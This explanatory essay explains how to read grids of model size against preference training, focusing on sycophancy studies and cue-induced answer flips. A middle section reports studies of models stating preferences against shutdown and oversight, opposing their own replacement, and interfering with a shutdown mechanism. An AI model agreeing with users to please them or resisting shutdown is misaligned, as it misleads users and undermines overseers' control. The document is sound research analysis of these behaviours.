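# Reading model-size and preference-training experiments without crediting one factor for the work of the other

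## What the grid shows and the two ways it is misread

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Developers turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT by training it further, in part on people's judgements of which answer is better. Both the size of the model and the amount of this further training can change how the assistant behaves. To separate these effects, researchers often test one behaviour on models of several sizes, each with several amounts of further training. The results form a grid, with size along one axis and training along the other. Each cell is one combination of the two, usually represented by a single trained model.

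Sycophancy, a much-studied example, means giving the answer the user favours because the user favours it. Readers of a sycophancy grid tend to conclude that there is one cause, such as "RLHF makes models sycophantic" or "bigger models are more sycophantic". RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known way of training on preferences. Either claim can be right, but each is easy to get wrong in its own way. Understanding how requires knowing roughly how developers train these models and what the tests measure.

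### From text predictor to assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result, called a pretrained model or base model, continues text where an assistant would answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

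Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but now only on example prompts with good answers, so it learns to answer prompts.

Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert points out that fine-tuning on examples teaches the model a specific response, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

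Many recent recipes add another round of reinforcement learning, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, so a model "after post-training" may have been through three quite different procedures.

Preference training is a plausible cause of sycophancy. If people like it when an assistant agrees with them, they will mark the agreeable answer as better, and the training will reward agreement. But the plausibility of this mechanism doesn't establish how much of a given model's sycophancy it accounts for.

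### What the two axes measure

Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The amount of preference training is harder to define, and studies measure it in different ways.

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, measured the amount of RLHF training in steps, where one step is one update of the model's parameters during reinforcement learning. They trained models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and examined each after 50 steps and then at every multiple of 100 up to 1,000. The grid therefore has 88 cells, with eleven amounts of training for each of the eight sizes. All the runs used the same human feedback data. The eleven cells for each size are snapshots from a single training run, so they show one model at different stages rather than eleven separately trained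 models.

They added the second axis because earlier work had found that the amount of RLHF could significantly change a model's scores on tests of personality, political preference and harm, even when its size stayed the same. A comparison between sizes that lets the amount of RLHF vary therefore mixes the effects of size and RLHF. The lowest amount of RLHF in the grid is 50 steps, so it has no column for models without preference training.

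In other studies, the training axis consists of stages. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, compared each of Google's PaLM models, from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, with an instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so an effect along that axis is not evidence for or against an effect of preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three openly documented models from pretraining through fine-tuning and preference training to release. Those models have 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they come from different families, so treating them as a size axis confuses the effect of size with the effects of different data and recipes.

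### A sycophancy question

The opinion tests in this literature mostly use a format that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in 2022. A made-up user gives a short biography, states a view, and asks the model to take a side. Here is an invented item of that kind:

> Hello, my name is Ruth. I teach geography at a secondary school and spend most weekends cycling. I think cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. Do you agree or disagree with the following claim? Cities should let drivers enter the centre free of charge.
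>
> (A) Agree
> (B) Disagree

The sycophantic answer is (B), because Ruth would disagree with the claim. In these studies, "agreement" means agreement with the user, whichever letter that is. The real items cover politics, philosophy and research on language processing, where people hold different views and the tester has no answer key. The score is the share of items on which the model sides with the user.

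With two options, the neutral score is 50%. A model that ignores Ruth and answers from a fixed opinion will match only the users who share that opinion, which is half of them if the test contains equally many users on each side. A model that picks letters at random also scores 50%.

This depends on the balance of views among the invented users. If 70% of them held the view that the model would have picked anyway, a model that ignored them would score 70% and look sycophantic. Wei and colleagues checked for this by deleting the users' opinions from the prompts, and found that the models then did not favor the answers that would have matched those opinions. Yang and colleagues likewise treat 50% as neutral.

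A score of 50% is still ambiguous, since a model can get it either by answering independently of the user's opinion or by failing to understand the prompt. A small model that cannot follow the paragraph about Ruth will score 50% for the second reason. Similarly, Wei and colleagues suggest that one reason larger models score higher may be that they are better at working out which option matches the user's opinion.

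A model that followed the user on 60% of the questions and split evenly on the other 40% would score 60 plus 20, or 80%. A score of 80% therefore does not mean that the model followed the user on 80% of the questions.

The 50% mark applies only to this format. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses factual multiple-choice questions and measures a flip rate, which is how often a model switches to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt on questions it got right on its own. A model that ignores suggestions has a flip rate close to zero.

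### Simple effects, main effects and interactions

Three statistical terms are especially useful for reading a grid. Lane's *Multi-Factor Between-Subjects Designs* defines a simple effect as the effect of one variable at a single level of the other. The effect of preference training in small models is one simple effect, and its effect in large models is another. A main effect is the effect of one variable averaged over the levels of the other. An interaction exists when the simple effects differ, meaning that the effect of training depends on size.

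Small invented grids make this concrete. The numbers are percentages of answers that side with the user. Suppose only size matters:

| | No preference training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 50 |
| Large model | 80 | 80 |

Going from small to large adds 30 points in either column. Going from left to right adds nothing in either row. Now suppose only training matters:

| | No preference training | Preference training |
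|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 80 |
| Large model | 50 | 80 |

Preference training now accounts for the 30 points at both model sizes. The large model with preference training, in the bottom right cell, has the same score as before. That cell most resembles the assistants people use, but its score alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Both factors can matter and simply add up:

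| | No preference training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 60 |
| Large model | 70 | 80 |

The bottom right cell is again 80. Training adds 10 points at either size, and size adds 20 at either level of training. There is no interaction, so each main effect equals the corresponding simple effects, and "training adds 10 points" is true of every model in the grid.

Things get harder when training matters only in large models:

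| | No preference training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 50 |
| Large model | 70 | 85 |

Preference training adds nothing to the small model and 15 points to the large one. Size adds 20 points before preference training and 35 after it. The interaction is 15 points, whether calculated from the two effects of training (15 minus 0) or the two effects of size (35 minus 20). The main effect of training is 7.5 points, the average of 0 and 15, so it doesn't match the effect on either model.

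Kelemen, Jhangiani and colleagues (2023) warn about this in *Interpreting the Results of a Factorial Experiment*, using an example from psychology. In one experiment, people in a messy room made harsher moral judgements than people in a clean one. But the difference came entirely from the half of participants with high "private body consciousness", a trait the experimenters had measured. The state of the room made no difference among the other half, so the general statement about messy rooms did not hold for them.

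### The two errors

The first error is to blame preference training for what large pretrained models already do. The left-hand cell of a grid like the last one is often missing, because most developers do not release the intermediate versions of their models. If it were missing from the large model's row, the row would show only that the assistant sides with users 85% of the time after preference training. Readers could compare that figure only with the neutral 50%, so all 35 points would seem to come from preference training. In fact, the left-hand cell is 70%, so the model was already 20 points above neutral and preference training added 15.

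Researchers can make this mistake too. Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both describe attributing sycophancy to preference training as the common view, and Yang and colleagues add that people have rarely tested it against the earlier stages. When they tested it, their three pretrained models sided with the user on 71 to 72% of opinion questions, and the preference stage added between 0 and about 7 points. Wei and colleagues summarize the grid of Anthropic's 2022 results inconsistently. In one place they write that RLHF increases sycophancy, and in another that RLHF does not reduce it and sometimes increases it. Only the second wording allows for the possibility that a model was sycophantic before RLHF began.

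The opposite error is to credit size with gains that appear only after preference training. In the right-hand column of the same invented grid, which shows models with preference training, the small model scores 50 and the large one 85, so size seems to add 35 points. Among models without preference training, size adds only 20. The other 15 points appear only when a model is both large and preference-trained, so researchers who tested only preference-trained models could not detect that those points depend on both factors.

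Ganguli and colleagues report that the ability to avoid biased answers when told to do so emerges at 22 billion parameters. This finding is easy to misread as an effect of size alone. Every model in their grid had at least 50 steps of RLHF, so the grid can't show whether a 22-billion-parameter model without RLHF would have the ability too. They rightly limit their conclusion to models with enough parameters and enough RLHF.

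Both mistaken readers of the invented grid subtract 50 from 85 and credit the whole 35-point difference to one factor. The four cells together support a different account, in which 20 of those points come with size alone, none come with training alone, and 15 require both.

Even after the first error is corrected, preference training may still account for some sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, sycophancy emerges at the DPO stage. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected answers matters. OLMo 3 7B is also one of the three models in which Yang and colleagues found a modest role for the preference stage, so the measured effect depends on the test as well as the model. Yao and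 colleagues similarly found different results for two kinds of sycophancy. The base models they tested already gave way to claims in the prompt, but largely kept their answers when a user objected afterwards. Every post-trained version gave way to such objections more often than its base model did.

So a grid needs reading in a certain order, because a mistake at an early step spoils the later ones:

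1. Look at the zero-training column. If the behaviour is already there, preference training did not create it.
2. Make the cells comparable. Pretrained models and assistants usually need different prompts, and it is easy to mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the training.
3. Compare sizes within one level of training, and levels of training within one size, so that only one thing changes at a time.
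4. Estimate the interaction, and choose the scale on which to measure it. A model at 95% has little room left to rise.
5. Separate the stages and amounts of training that the word "trained" lumps together.
6. Report the whole grid, dull cells included.
7. Only then name a cause.

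## Checking what models do before any preference training

The best-known grid in this literature comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in 2022 by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. Language models wrote the test questions, and other language models answered them. The paper introduced the opinion test with the made-up biography. Its grid also has a column that many later studies lack, for models with zero steps of RLHF. The figures given here for the grid come from published accounts of the paper and from readers who estimated values from its charts, so they could easily be a few points off.

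### Agreement with the user

One axis of the grid covers seven model sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, according to Astral Codex Ten's January 2023 blog essay *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* The other axis counts steps of RLHF, which in this case rewarded helpful answers but left out the usual training against harmful ones. This omission makes little difference to the results on agreement but a good deal to the results on shutdown.

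The political questions came with 10,000 biographies, half of them of liberals and half of conservatives, so the neutral score is 50%. One invented user, a liberal from Chicago who volunteers for progressive campaigns, asks the model to choose between a smaller government with fewer services and a bigger one with more. She never says which she prefers, so the model has to infer it. This is easy because the biographies are heavily stereotyped, and most of the conservatives are named John Smith or Tom Smith.

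The smallest models still could not do it. Agreement began to climb only past roughly 10 billion parameters, and one reader of the chart put the 52-billion-parameter model at about 75% with no RLHF at all. More RLHF changed very little, and Astral Codex Ten concluded that it "barely matters". Another reader estimated that 1,000 steps of RLHF moved the score by less than 5 points. A third noticed that agreement fell slightly with more steps at 22 billion parameters. That reader also noticed that at 52 billion the pretrained model was at the low end, and the RLHF models showed no trend among themselves.

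Perez and colleagues interpret their own results in much the same way. In the passage that later discussions quote, they say sycophancy is similar at every number of RLHF steps, including zero. They add that RLHF does not train sycophancy away and may encourage models to "retain" it, which implies that the models were already sycophantic before RLHF.

So RLHF did not create the agreement these models show on this test. Before any RLHF, agreement already rises by about 25 points from the smallest models to the largest. RLHF may have added a few points at most, and at 22 billion parameters it appears to have reduced agreement.

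RLHF is still partly to blame, because it was supposed to turn a text predictor into a good assistant and it left this fault in place. If the reward model had penalized agreement for its own sake, 1,000 steps of RLHF should have lowered the score.

The usual mechanism can also still operate under some conditions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the starting model would produce. That condition can hold for one reward model and not for another, and flat rows like Anthropic's are unsurprising when it doesn't hold.

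Perez and colleagues suggested that a pretrained model may agree with users because web text contains many conversations between people with similar views, for instance on discussion sites. A model trained on such text could side with a user who says she is a liberal from Chicago simply because it predicts that her conversation partner is liberal too. It is debatable whether this counts as sycophancy, since the agreement would come from the training text and not from seeking approval, although the user gets the same answer in both cases.

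The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the tendencies measured in the zero-training column belong to a character, the "Assistant" that the prompt leads the model to imitate, and that the same model could imitate quite different characters. Perez partly agreed. His team had used a very bare prompt that labelled the human's and the assistant's turns, so he regarded the score as the share of possible assistants that would show the behaviour under that prompt. He accepted that other prompts might give other results, and that the paper should perhaps have attributed the behaviour to the model and the prompt together. That attribution seems right, and it applies to every zero-training cell in this literature.

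### Stated wishes about shutdown

Perez and colleagues also asked the models about being shut down, having their goals changed and gaining power. These questionnaires record which answer a model prefers, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if someone tried to shut it down.

By one commenter's reading of the chart, with zero steps of preference training, the models of 22 and 52 billion parameters gave the self-preserving answer about 60% of the time, while the smaller ones clustered around 50%. On that reading, only the two largest models leaned toward self-preservation before any preference training, and the lean was small. The commenter also suggested that a much larger model might lean much further, but two results about ten percentage points above neutral, read off a chart, are weak evidence for that.

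Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, summarizes the two findings separately: larger models stated stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and models with more RLHF stated stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. Astral Codex Ten reports that RLHF also made the models more likely to want power and to want less human oversight, though less likely to want to copy themselves.

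So RLHF can be blamed for the shutdown result, though not for the agreement result, but this applies only to RLHF for helpfulness alone. One guess, from Astral Codex Ten, is that this training taught the models to answer every question as a nice, helpful person would. One of the power questions offers the model the job of mayor in a small town whose people believe it would greatly improve things. A helpful person might well say yes, and the test counts that answer as a wish for power. If this guess is right, the effect comes from what the raters rewarded, and RLHF that also punished alarming answers could lower the score. A lower score might mean that the model had lost the tendency, or only that it had stopped admitting to it.

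### What the 2026 self-preservation studies add

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) take the second possibility seriously. They argue that RLHF may teach models to deny any wish to survive, which would make direct questions useless, so they test whether a model's decisions are inconsistent instead. The model sees benchmark scores for two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and decides whether to switch. It decides twice with identical scores, first in the role of the system in use and then in the role of the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it opposes the switch in the first role and favours it in the second.

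Bias rates for 23 models ranged from 3.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 77.7% (a version of Grok 4) across 1,000 scenarios. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, which left room to argue about the drawbacks of switching.

All 23 are released models that developers had tuned to follow instructions or reason. The table includes no pretrained model, so it can't be used to test the idea that motivated the study. It also can't support the suggestion that safety tuning explains Claude's low rate, because there is no version of Claude from before that tuning to compare with.

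A column for pretrained models would need careful reading, because a small pretrained model might be guessing. The rate for a perfectly consistent model is 0%, but a model that tossed a coin in each role would give the self-preserving combination 25% of the time. It would give the opposite combination just as often. Migliarini and colleagues describe that opposite combination as extremely rare, so the models they tested were evidently not guessing.

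Writing out reasoning before answering may account for most of the difference between two versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The Instruct version has a rate of 76.6%, while the Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning, has a rate of 33.2%. Migliarini and colleagues attribute this 43-point difference to reasoning capabilities learned by reinforcement learning. But they also tested the smaller Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and off. Its rate was 41.6% with reasoning and 85.6% without, a gap of 44 points with no change in training. The 33.2% figure is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 14 points across runs.

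Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, does include pretrained models. He gave 76 scenarios to Qwen3 at two sizes, in Base (pretrained), Instruct and Thinking versions. The scenarios cover shutdown avoidance, self-replication, hacking, deception and similar behaviour, and another model judged the answers. Each prompt ended with one of two short additions. One told the model to put finishing its task first and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and to comply with human overrides. These are the percentages of answers that the judge counted as showing such behaviour:

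| | Base | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, encouraging addition | 65.9 | 71.8 | 81.7 |
| 30B, encouraging addition | 60.0 | 81.7 | 73.2 |
| 4B, forbidding addition | 23.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| 30B, forbidding addition | 25.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

In the Base column, pretrained models already produce the behaviour in at least 60% of their usable answers when the prompt encourages it, and the larger model does so no more often than the smaller one. When the prompt forbids the behaviour, the pretrained models still show it about a quarter of the time, while the post-trained versions drop below 10%. The clearest effect of post-training here was that the models obeyed the added instruction.

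This still isn't a close repeat of the 2022 comparison. There was no neutral prompt, so the table doesn't show what any of these models would do by default. The judge also discarded nonsensical answers, which only the Base models gave, so their percentages cover only the answers that remained. The post-trained versions also combine several kinds of training.

The abstract reports that the larger post-trained models have lower rates than the smaller ones under the forbidding addition. For the Instruct versions, the difference is 1.4 points, or about one scenario. Hoscilowicz writes in the limitations section that differences of a few points should count as no clear shift, which is a better reading of this difference than the abstract's.

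In a shutdown experiment on a single model with 0.8 billion parameters, Davaripour tested whether altering the model's internal activations could turn a choice to keep running into a choice to stop. In the held-out test scenarios, this happened in two cases, each time with the answers in only one of the two orders. Because the experiment used one model, it can't show the effect of model size or preference training. Davaripour also describes work by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which some tool-using frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. This is closer to real behaviour than any questionnaire, but frontier models are both large and preference-trained, so the result doesn't separate the two factors.

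### How citations lose the grid

The 2022 results need about two sentences to state correctly. Later papers usually give them one, or half of one.

The two conflicting summaries by Wei and colleagues are several pages apart. The one in which they attribute sycophancy only to RLHF comes at the start of their main experiment, as the "trend" they want to check in Google's models. They mention size there only to say that Anthropic's models go up to 52 billion parameters. The accurate summary, in which they add that size also increases sycophancy, comes later, in their discussion of related work, so a reader who stops after the main result will see only the inaccurate one.

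*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, says of model-written evaluations that "larger models and additional RLHF can increase sycophancy". The word "can" keeps the claim defensible, but the sentence lists model size, which had a 25-point effect, alongside RLHF, whose effect was a few points with an uncertain sign. It also groups sycophancy with shutdown aversion, on which RLHF had a larger effect. A paragraph later, the paper calls sycophancy a product of "the alignment pipeline itself", which Anthropic's results for models with no RLHF directly contradict.

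The same paper also makes the opposite mistake. After crediting preference training for what pretrained models already did, Pierucci and colleagues credit size for the moral self-correction results of Ganguli and colleagues. They report that the ability emerges at 22 billion parameters and improves with scale, but leave out that every model in that grid had received RLHF. Nobody had shown the result without preference training.

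*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* correctly cites Perez and colleagues (2022) for the statement that sycophancy tends to rise with model scale. But the sentence omits the 2022 finding most relevant to a paper about RLHF, which is that sycophancy changed little with the amount of RLHF training at a given model size.

Lack of space is a weak reason to omit results from before preference training. Yao and colleagues reported in one sentence that large pretrained models already sided with the user and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it.

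### The rerun on OpenAI's models

A correct citation can still mislead if readers take the 2022 column to describe pretrained models in general. Nostalgebraist found it bizarre that a pretrained model, told almost nothing about the assistant it was imitating, should expect that assistant to agree with the user, and reran one of the tests on models from OpenAI. The test was the one in which the user is a researcher with views about the field of language processing. The first run used random sets of 200 to 400 questions. These are the results for the larger models:

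| Model | Training | Agreement with user | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | pretrained only | 0.49 | 0.47–0.52 |
| code-davinci-002 | pretrained only | 0.57 | 0.55–0.60 |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 0.60 | 0.57–0.63 |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 0.95 | 0.93–0.96 |
| text-davinci-003 | reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 0.90–0.95 |

FeedME is OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had either written themselves or given top ratings.

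The pretrained models are close to neutral. A small pretrained model, curie, scored 0.48, so there was little sign of a steep rise with size. In a later, more careful run, davinci scored 53.7% and a newer pretrained model, davinci-002, scored 53.5%. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, then tested the pretrained version of GPT-4 on 1,000 questions and got 56.7%. That is probably a real lean, but a slight one for such a capable model.

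The strong agreement appears only after further training. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, so the pair is close to a row of a grid. The score rises from 0.57 for code-davinci-002 to 0.95 for text-davinci-002. The natural conclusion for this family is that post-training produced nearly all of the agreement, which is the reverse of the conclusion for Anthropic's models.

It still doesn't follow that RLHF made the models agree with users. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, and it agrees with users as much as text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-001 was also tuned with FeedME, but its agreement score is only 0.60. Nostalgebraist suspected that a change in the human feedback data caused this difference. That would fit, but the two models also use different pretrained models. Human approval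 could still be a cause, because FeedME uses people's ratings to choose its training examples. The results are only evidence against the idea that the reinforcement learning step was needed.

Why do the two companies' pretrained models differ? Perez and other readers proposed three technical explanations.

Perez suggested that the two analyses might have used different statistics. Anthropic had used the share of questions on which the agreeing answer was the more likely one, and nostalgebraist had used the average probability of the agreeing answer. If a pretrained model gives the agreeing answer a probability of 0.55 on every question, the average is 55% but the share is 100%. The explanation was reasonable, because pretraining teaches a model to spread its probability over everything plausible, and slight preferences for the agreeing answer on many questions could have produced Anthropic's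 high score. Nostalgebraist recalculated the results with Anthropic's statistic, and they barely changed.

Another reader noticed that the prompts ended differently. Anthropic's ended with the start of the assistant's reply, which said roughly that it believed the best answer was the following. Nostalgebraist's ended with only an opening bracket. With Anthropic's ending added, davinci rose from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002 fell from 53.5% to 52.6%. Changes this small, in opposite directions, can't explain the gap, though prompt format can matter much more in other comparisons.

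The last suggestion, that the "zero-step" models might already have been fine-tuned before RLHF, was the most damaging for the grid. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model fine-tuned to act as though it had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, a procedure called context distillation. If Perez and colleagues had done the same, the models in their zero-training column would already have been assistants, and their high scores would have been weak evidence about pretraining. Perez answered that the paper used no context distillation, which fits its description of the zero-step models as pretrained language models. Outsiders can't test this because no model was released, but there is no particular reason to doubt it.

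That leaves the training text as the most likely explanation. If the two corpora contain different amounts of friendly discussion or argument, the models trained on them could differ in how often they predict a reply that agrees. This is a guess by elimination, and nobody outside the companies can check it because neither has published its data.

### How far one column reaches

Results from models with no preference training can refute general claims. Anthropic's results show that a model can agree with users without preference training, so that training isn't necessary for the behavior. OpenAI's results show that a large pretrained model can be nearly neutral, so size doesn't guarantee it. But one company's results don't establish how another company's model behaves before preference training. Measuring how much preference training added to a third company's assistant therefore requires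 testing that company's own pretrained model with the same questions as the assistant.

In Google's PaLM models, which Wei and colleagues tested, agreement with users rises with size before any tuning, as it does in Anthropic's models. The three open pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested agree with users 71 to 72% of the time, though they have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Anthropic's models of that size were still close to 50%. The scoring differs, since Yang and colleagues had another model judge the answers and dropped the unclear ones, but they would have had to drop many answers for that to explain a gap of 20 points. The 10-billion-parameter threshold from 2022 seems to be specific to Anthropic's models.

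Findings also differ on how often pretrained models give in to pushback. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged. They also cite a study by Gupta and colleagues, which concluded that pretrained models from five families "barely cave". Differences in how the studies posed the challenge probably explain some of the gap.

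ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its conversations have since spread across the web. If a model was pretrained on later text, its training data includes a lot of text written by preference-trained assistants. When a prompt asks the model to continue as an assistant, it may imitate them, including any tendency to agree that they acquired from RLHF. The model still belongs in the zero-training column, since nobody has trained it on preferences, but some of its score may come from the preference training of other companies' models, whose outputs were in its pretraining text.

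Perez and colleagues' models are too old to have been pretrained on assistant conversations. The models that Yang and colleagues tested may have been, which would help explain why such small models agree so readily. Researchers could check this, at least in part, for OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have published their pretraining data. They could look for assistant conversations in the data and train a small model with those removed. They can't search the data for the third model, Tülu 3, because it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is not public.

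## Making pretrained and trained models comparable

In the rerun on OpenAI's models, changing the prompt's ending moved the scores by at most three points, but other comparisons between pretrained models and assistants depend heavily on the prompt. A pretrained model continues text, so researchers usually give it the question, the lettered options and a closing "Answer:" as plain text. An assistant works in chat format, where special markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Post-training teaches a model to answer after those markers, whereas a pretrained model may write almost anything there.

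In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B the same 383 multiple-choice items in plain text and in chat format, each with and without a cue. A cue is a piece of text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B". In plain text, the model answered 183 items correctly without the cue, and adding the cue switched 77% of those answers to the wrong option. In chat format, it answered 11 correctly without the cue, and adding the cue switched none of them. The weights were the same in both runs, so the zero-training column would show a switch rate of 77% or 0% depending on the format.

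### Pretrained models that hardly ever flipped

The "barely cave" finding that Yao and colleagues cite comes from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026). They tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families with seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier answer by the assistant.

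Within each family, the pretrained and tuned models received exactly the same prompts, presumably in chat format, so that only the weights differed. Four of the five pretrained models had under 5% as many flips as their tuned versions:

| Model | Flips, pretrained | Flips, tuned | Share flipped, pretrained | Share flipped, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 32% |
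| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54% | 24% |

Each share is the number of flips divided by the number of items on which the model either flipped or kept the right answer. Gupta and colleagues concluded from the counts that susceptibility to cues comes largely from "alignment tuning", their name for all of post-training, and not from pretraining.

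Counts exaggerate the gap because the pretrained models had far fewer correct answers to give up. Pretrained Llama had 3,173 in the comparison, and tuned Llama had 12,686. The share of correct answers given up accounts for this, and it still differs greatly between pretrained and tuned models. So either the July conclusion is right or there is something odd about the few items that the pretrained models got right.

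A model that can't use the format might answer "A" to every question. It would be right on every item whose answer happens to be A, and no cue would change its answer. The scoring would count each of those items as a correct answer maintained under pressure.

The July paper also has evidence from the models' internal activations. For each kind of cue, the team computed the difference between a model's average activations on prompts where it flipped and on prompts where it did not. Subtracting this difference from the activations while the tuned models answered restored the right answer in 7 to 20% of flips, compared with under 5% for a random vector of matched strength.

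Most pretrained models flipped too rarely for this method, so the team tested whether a pretrained model's activations could separate the prompts on which its tuned version flipped from those on which it didn't. Adding the cue improved the separation by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families with few flips, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent signal in the tuned models was 0.20 to 0.31 above a random baseline.

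This evidence is weaker than it looks. The team read the activations at the point where the answer should begin, and those activations may contain little useful information if the model isn't about to answer. The labels also come from the tuned model, so they mark where that model flips, and the pretrained model may flip elsewhere.

### The same comparison in two formats

Gupta, Zhang and Jin, who wrote the October paper, also wrote the July paper with two others. Both papers use the same benchmark of cues. The October result therefore amounts to a correction from within the group, and an independent replication would still be useful.

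This time they tested six pairs of models in both formats. They compared each pair only on items that both models answered correctly without the cue in the format concerned. These are the percentages of those items on which each model flipped:

| Model | Items, chat | Pretrained, chat | Tuned, chat | Items, plain | Pretrained, plain | Tuned, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 37 | 0 | 62 | 93 | 70 | 62 |
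| Gemma 2 9B | 51 | 2 | 37 | 207 | 71 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 0 | 48 | 173 | 75 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 207 | 46 | 14 | 254 | 51 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88 | 20 | 15 | 294 | 25 | 8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31 | 19 | 77 | 142 | 33 | 43 |

In chat format, tuning seems to add flips in the two Gemmas, Llama and OLMo 2. These four models also have the fewest shared items, because their pretrained versions got only 11 to 16% of the questions right in that format, less than the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options.

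In plain text, the increase becomes a decrease in Gemma 9B and Llama. It disappears in Gemma 2B, where the small drop could be due to chance. Counting the two Qwen models, tuning significantly lowers the flip rate in four of the six models.

OLMo 2 is the exception, since its flip rate rises from 33% to 43% even in plain text. The rise is significant (p = 0.04) when Gupta and colleagues read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters. When they score the text the models write, the flip rate rises from 37% to 44%, which is not significant (p = 0.21). One result at p = 0.04 among six comparisons is weak evidence, although training recipes differ and OLMo's may really have this effect.

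The table also helps explain why Qwen was the exception in the July results. Pretrained Qwen2.5 7B was the only model of that size that could answer properly in chat format, and the only one that flipped often there. The July paper notes that Qwen's developers used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Qwen may have learned the format from that data, though nobody has tested this. If so, Qwen was unusual in being able to use the format, but about as ready as other models to follow a cue.

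Comparing models in plain text isn't neutral, even with matched items and a shared format. People don't normally use an assistant that way, and a tuned model may behave differently outside its usual format. The plain-text columns do rule out the claim that pretrained models in general resist cues.

### How the flips reach the chat format

Pretrained models that follow cues in plain text need very little further training to follow them in chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, then tested it in chat format on 400 cued prompts on which Meta's tuned version flips. It chose the cued option on 86 to 94% of them, depending on which examples were used. The Tülu 3 SFT model, which its developers built from the same pretrained Llama with 939,000 examples, chose it on 80%. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer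 code was enough to reach 81 to 91%.

These percentages come from prompts chosen because a tuned model flips on them, and they include questions the model couldn't answer even without the cue. Without it, the lightly tuned models got about half right, compared with 73% for the Tülu model. But on prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers, the cue raised the probability of the wrong option about as much in the lightly tuned Llama as in the Tülu model.

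Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the pretrained model's rate of choosing the cued option from 22% to 69%, without any further training. The user and assistant markers mattered. On 41 items that the model answered correctly either way, it changed its answer on 19 when the turns had the markers and on none when the same text appeared without them.

In a further experiment, copying the first twelve layers of the Tülu SFT model into the pretrained Llama increased both correct answers and flips. Accuracy without the cue rose from 3% to 72%, and the rate of choosing the cued option rose from 21% to 90%.

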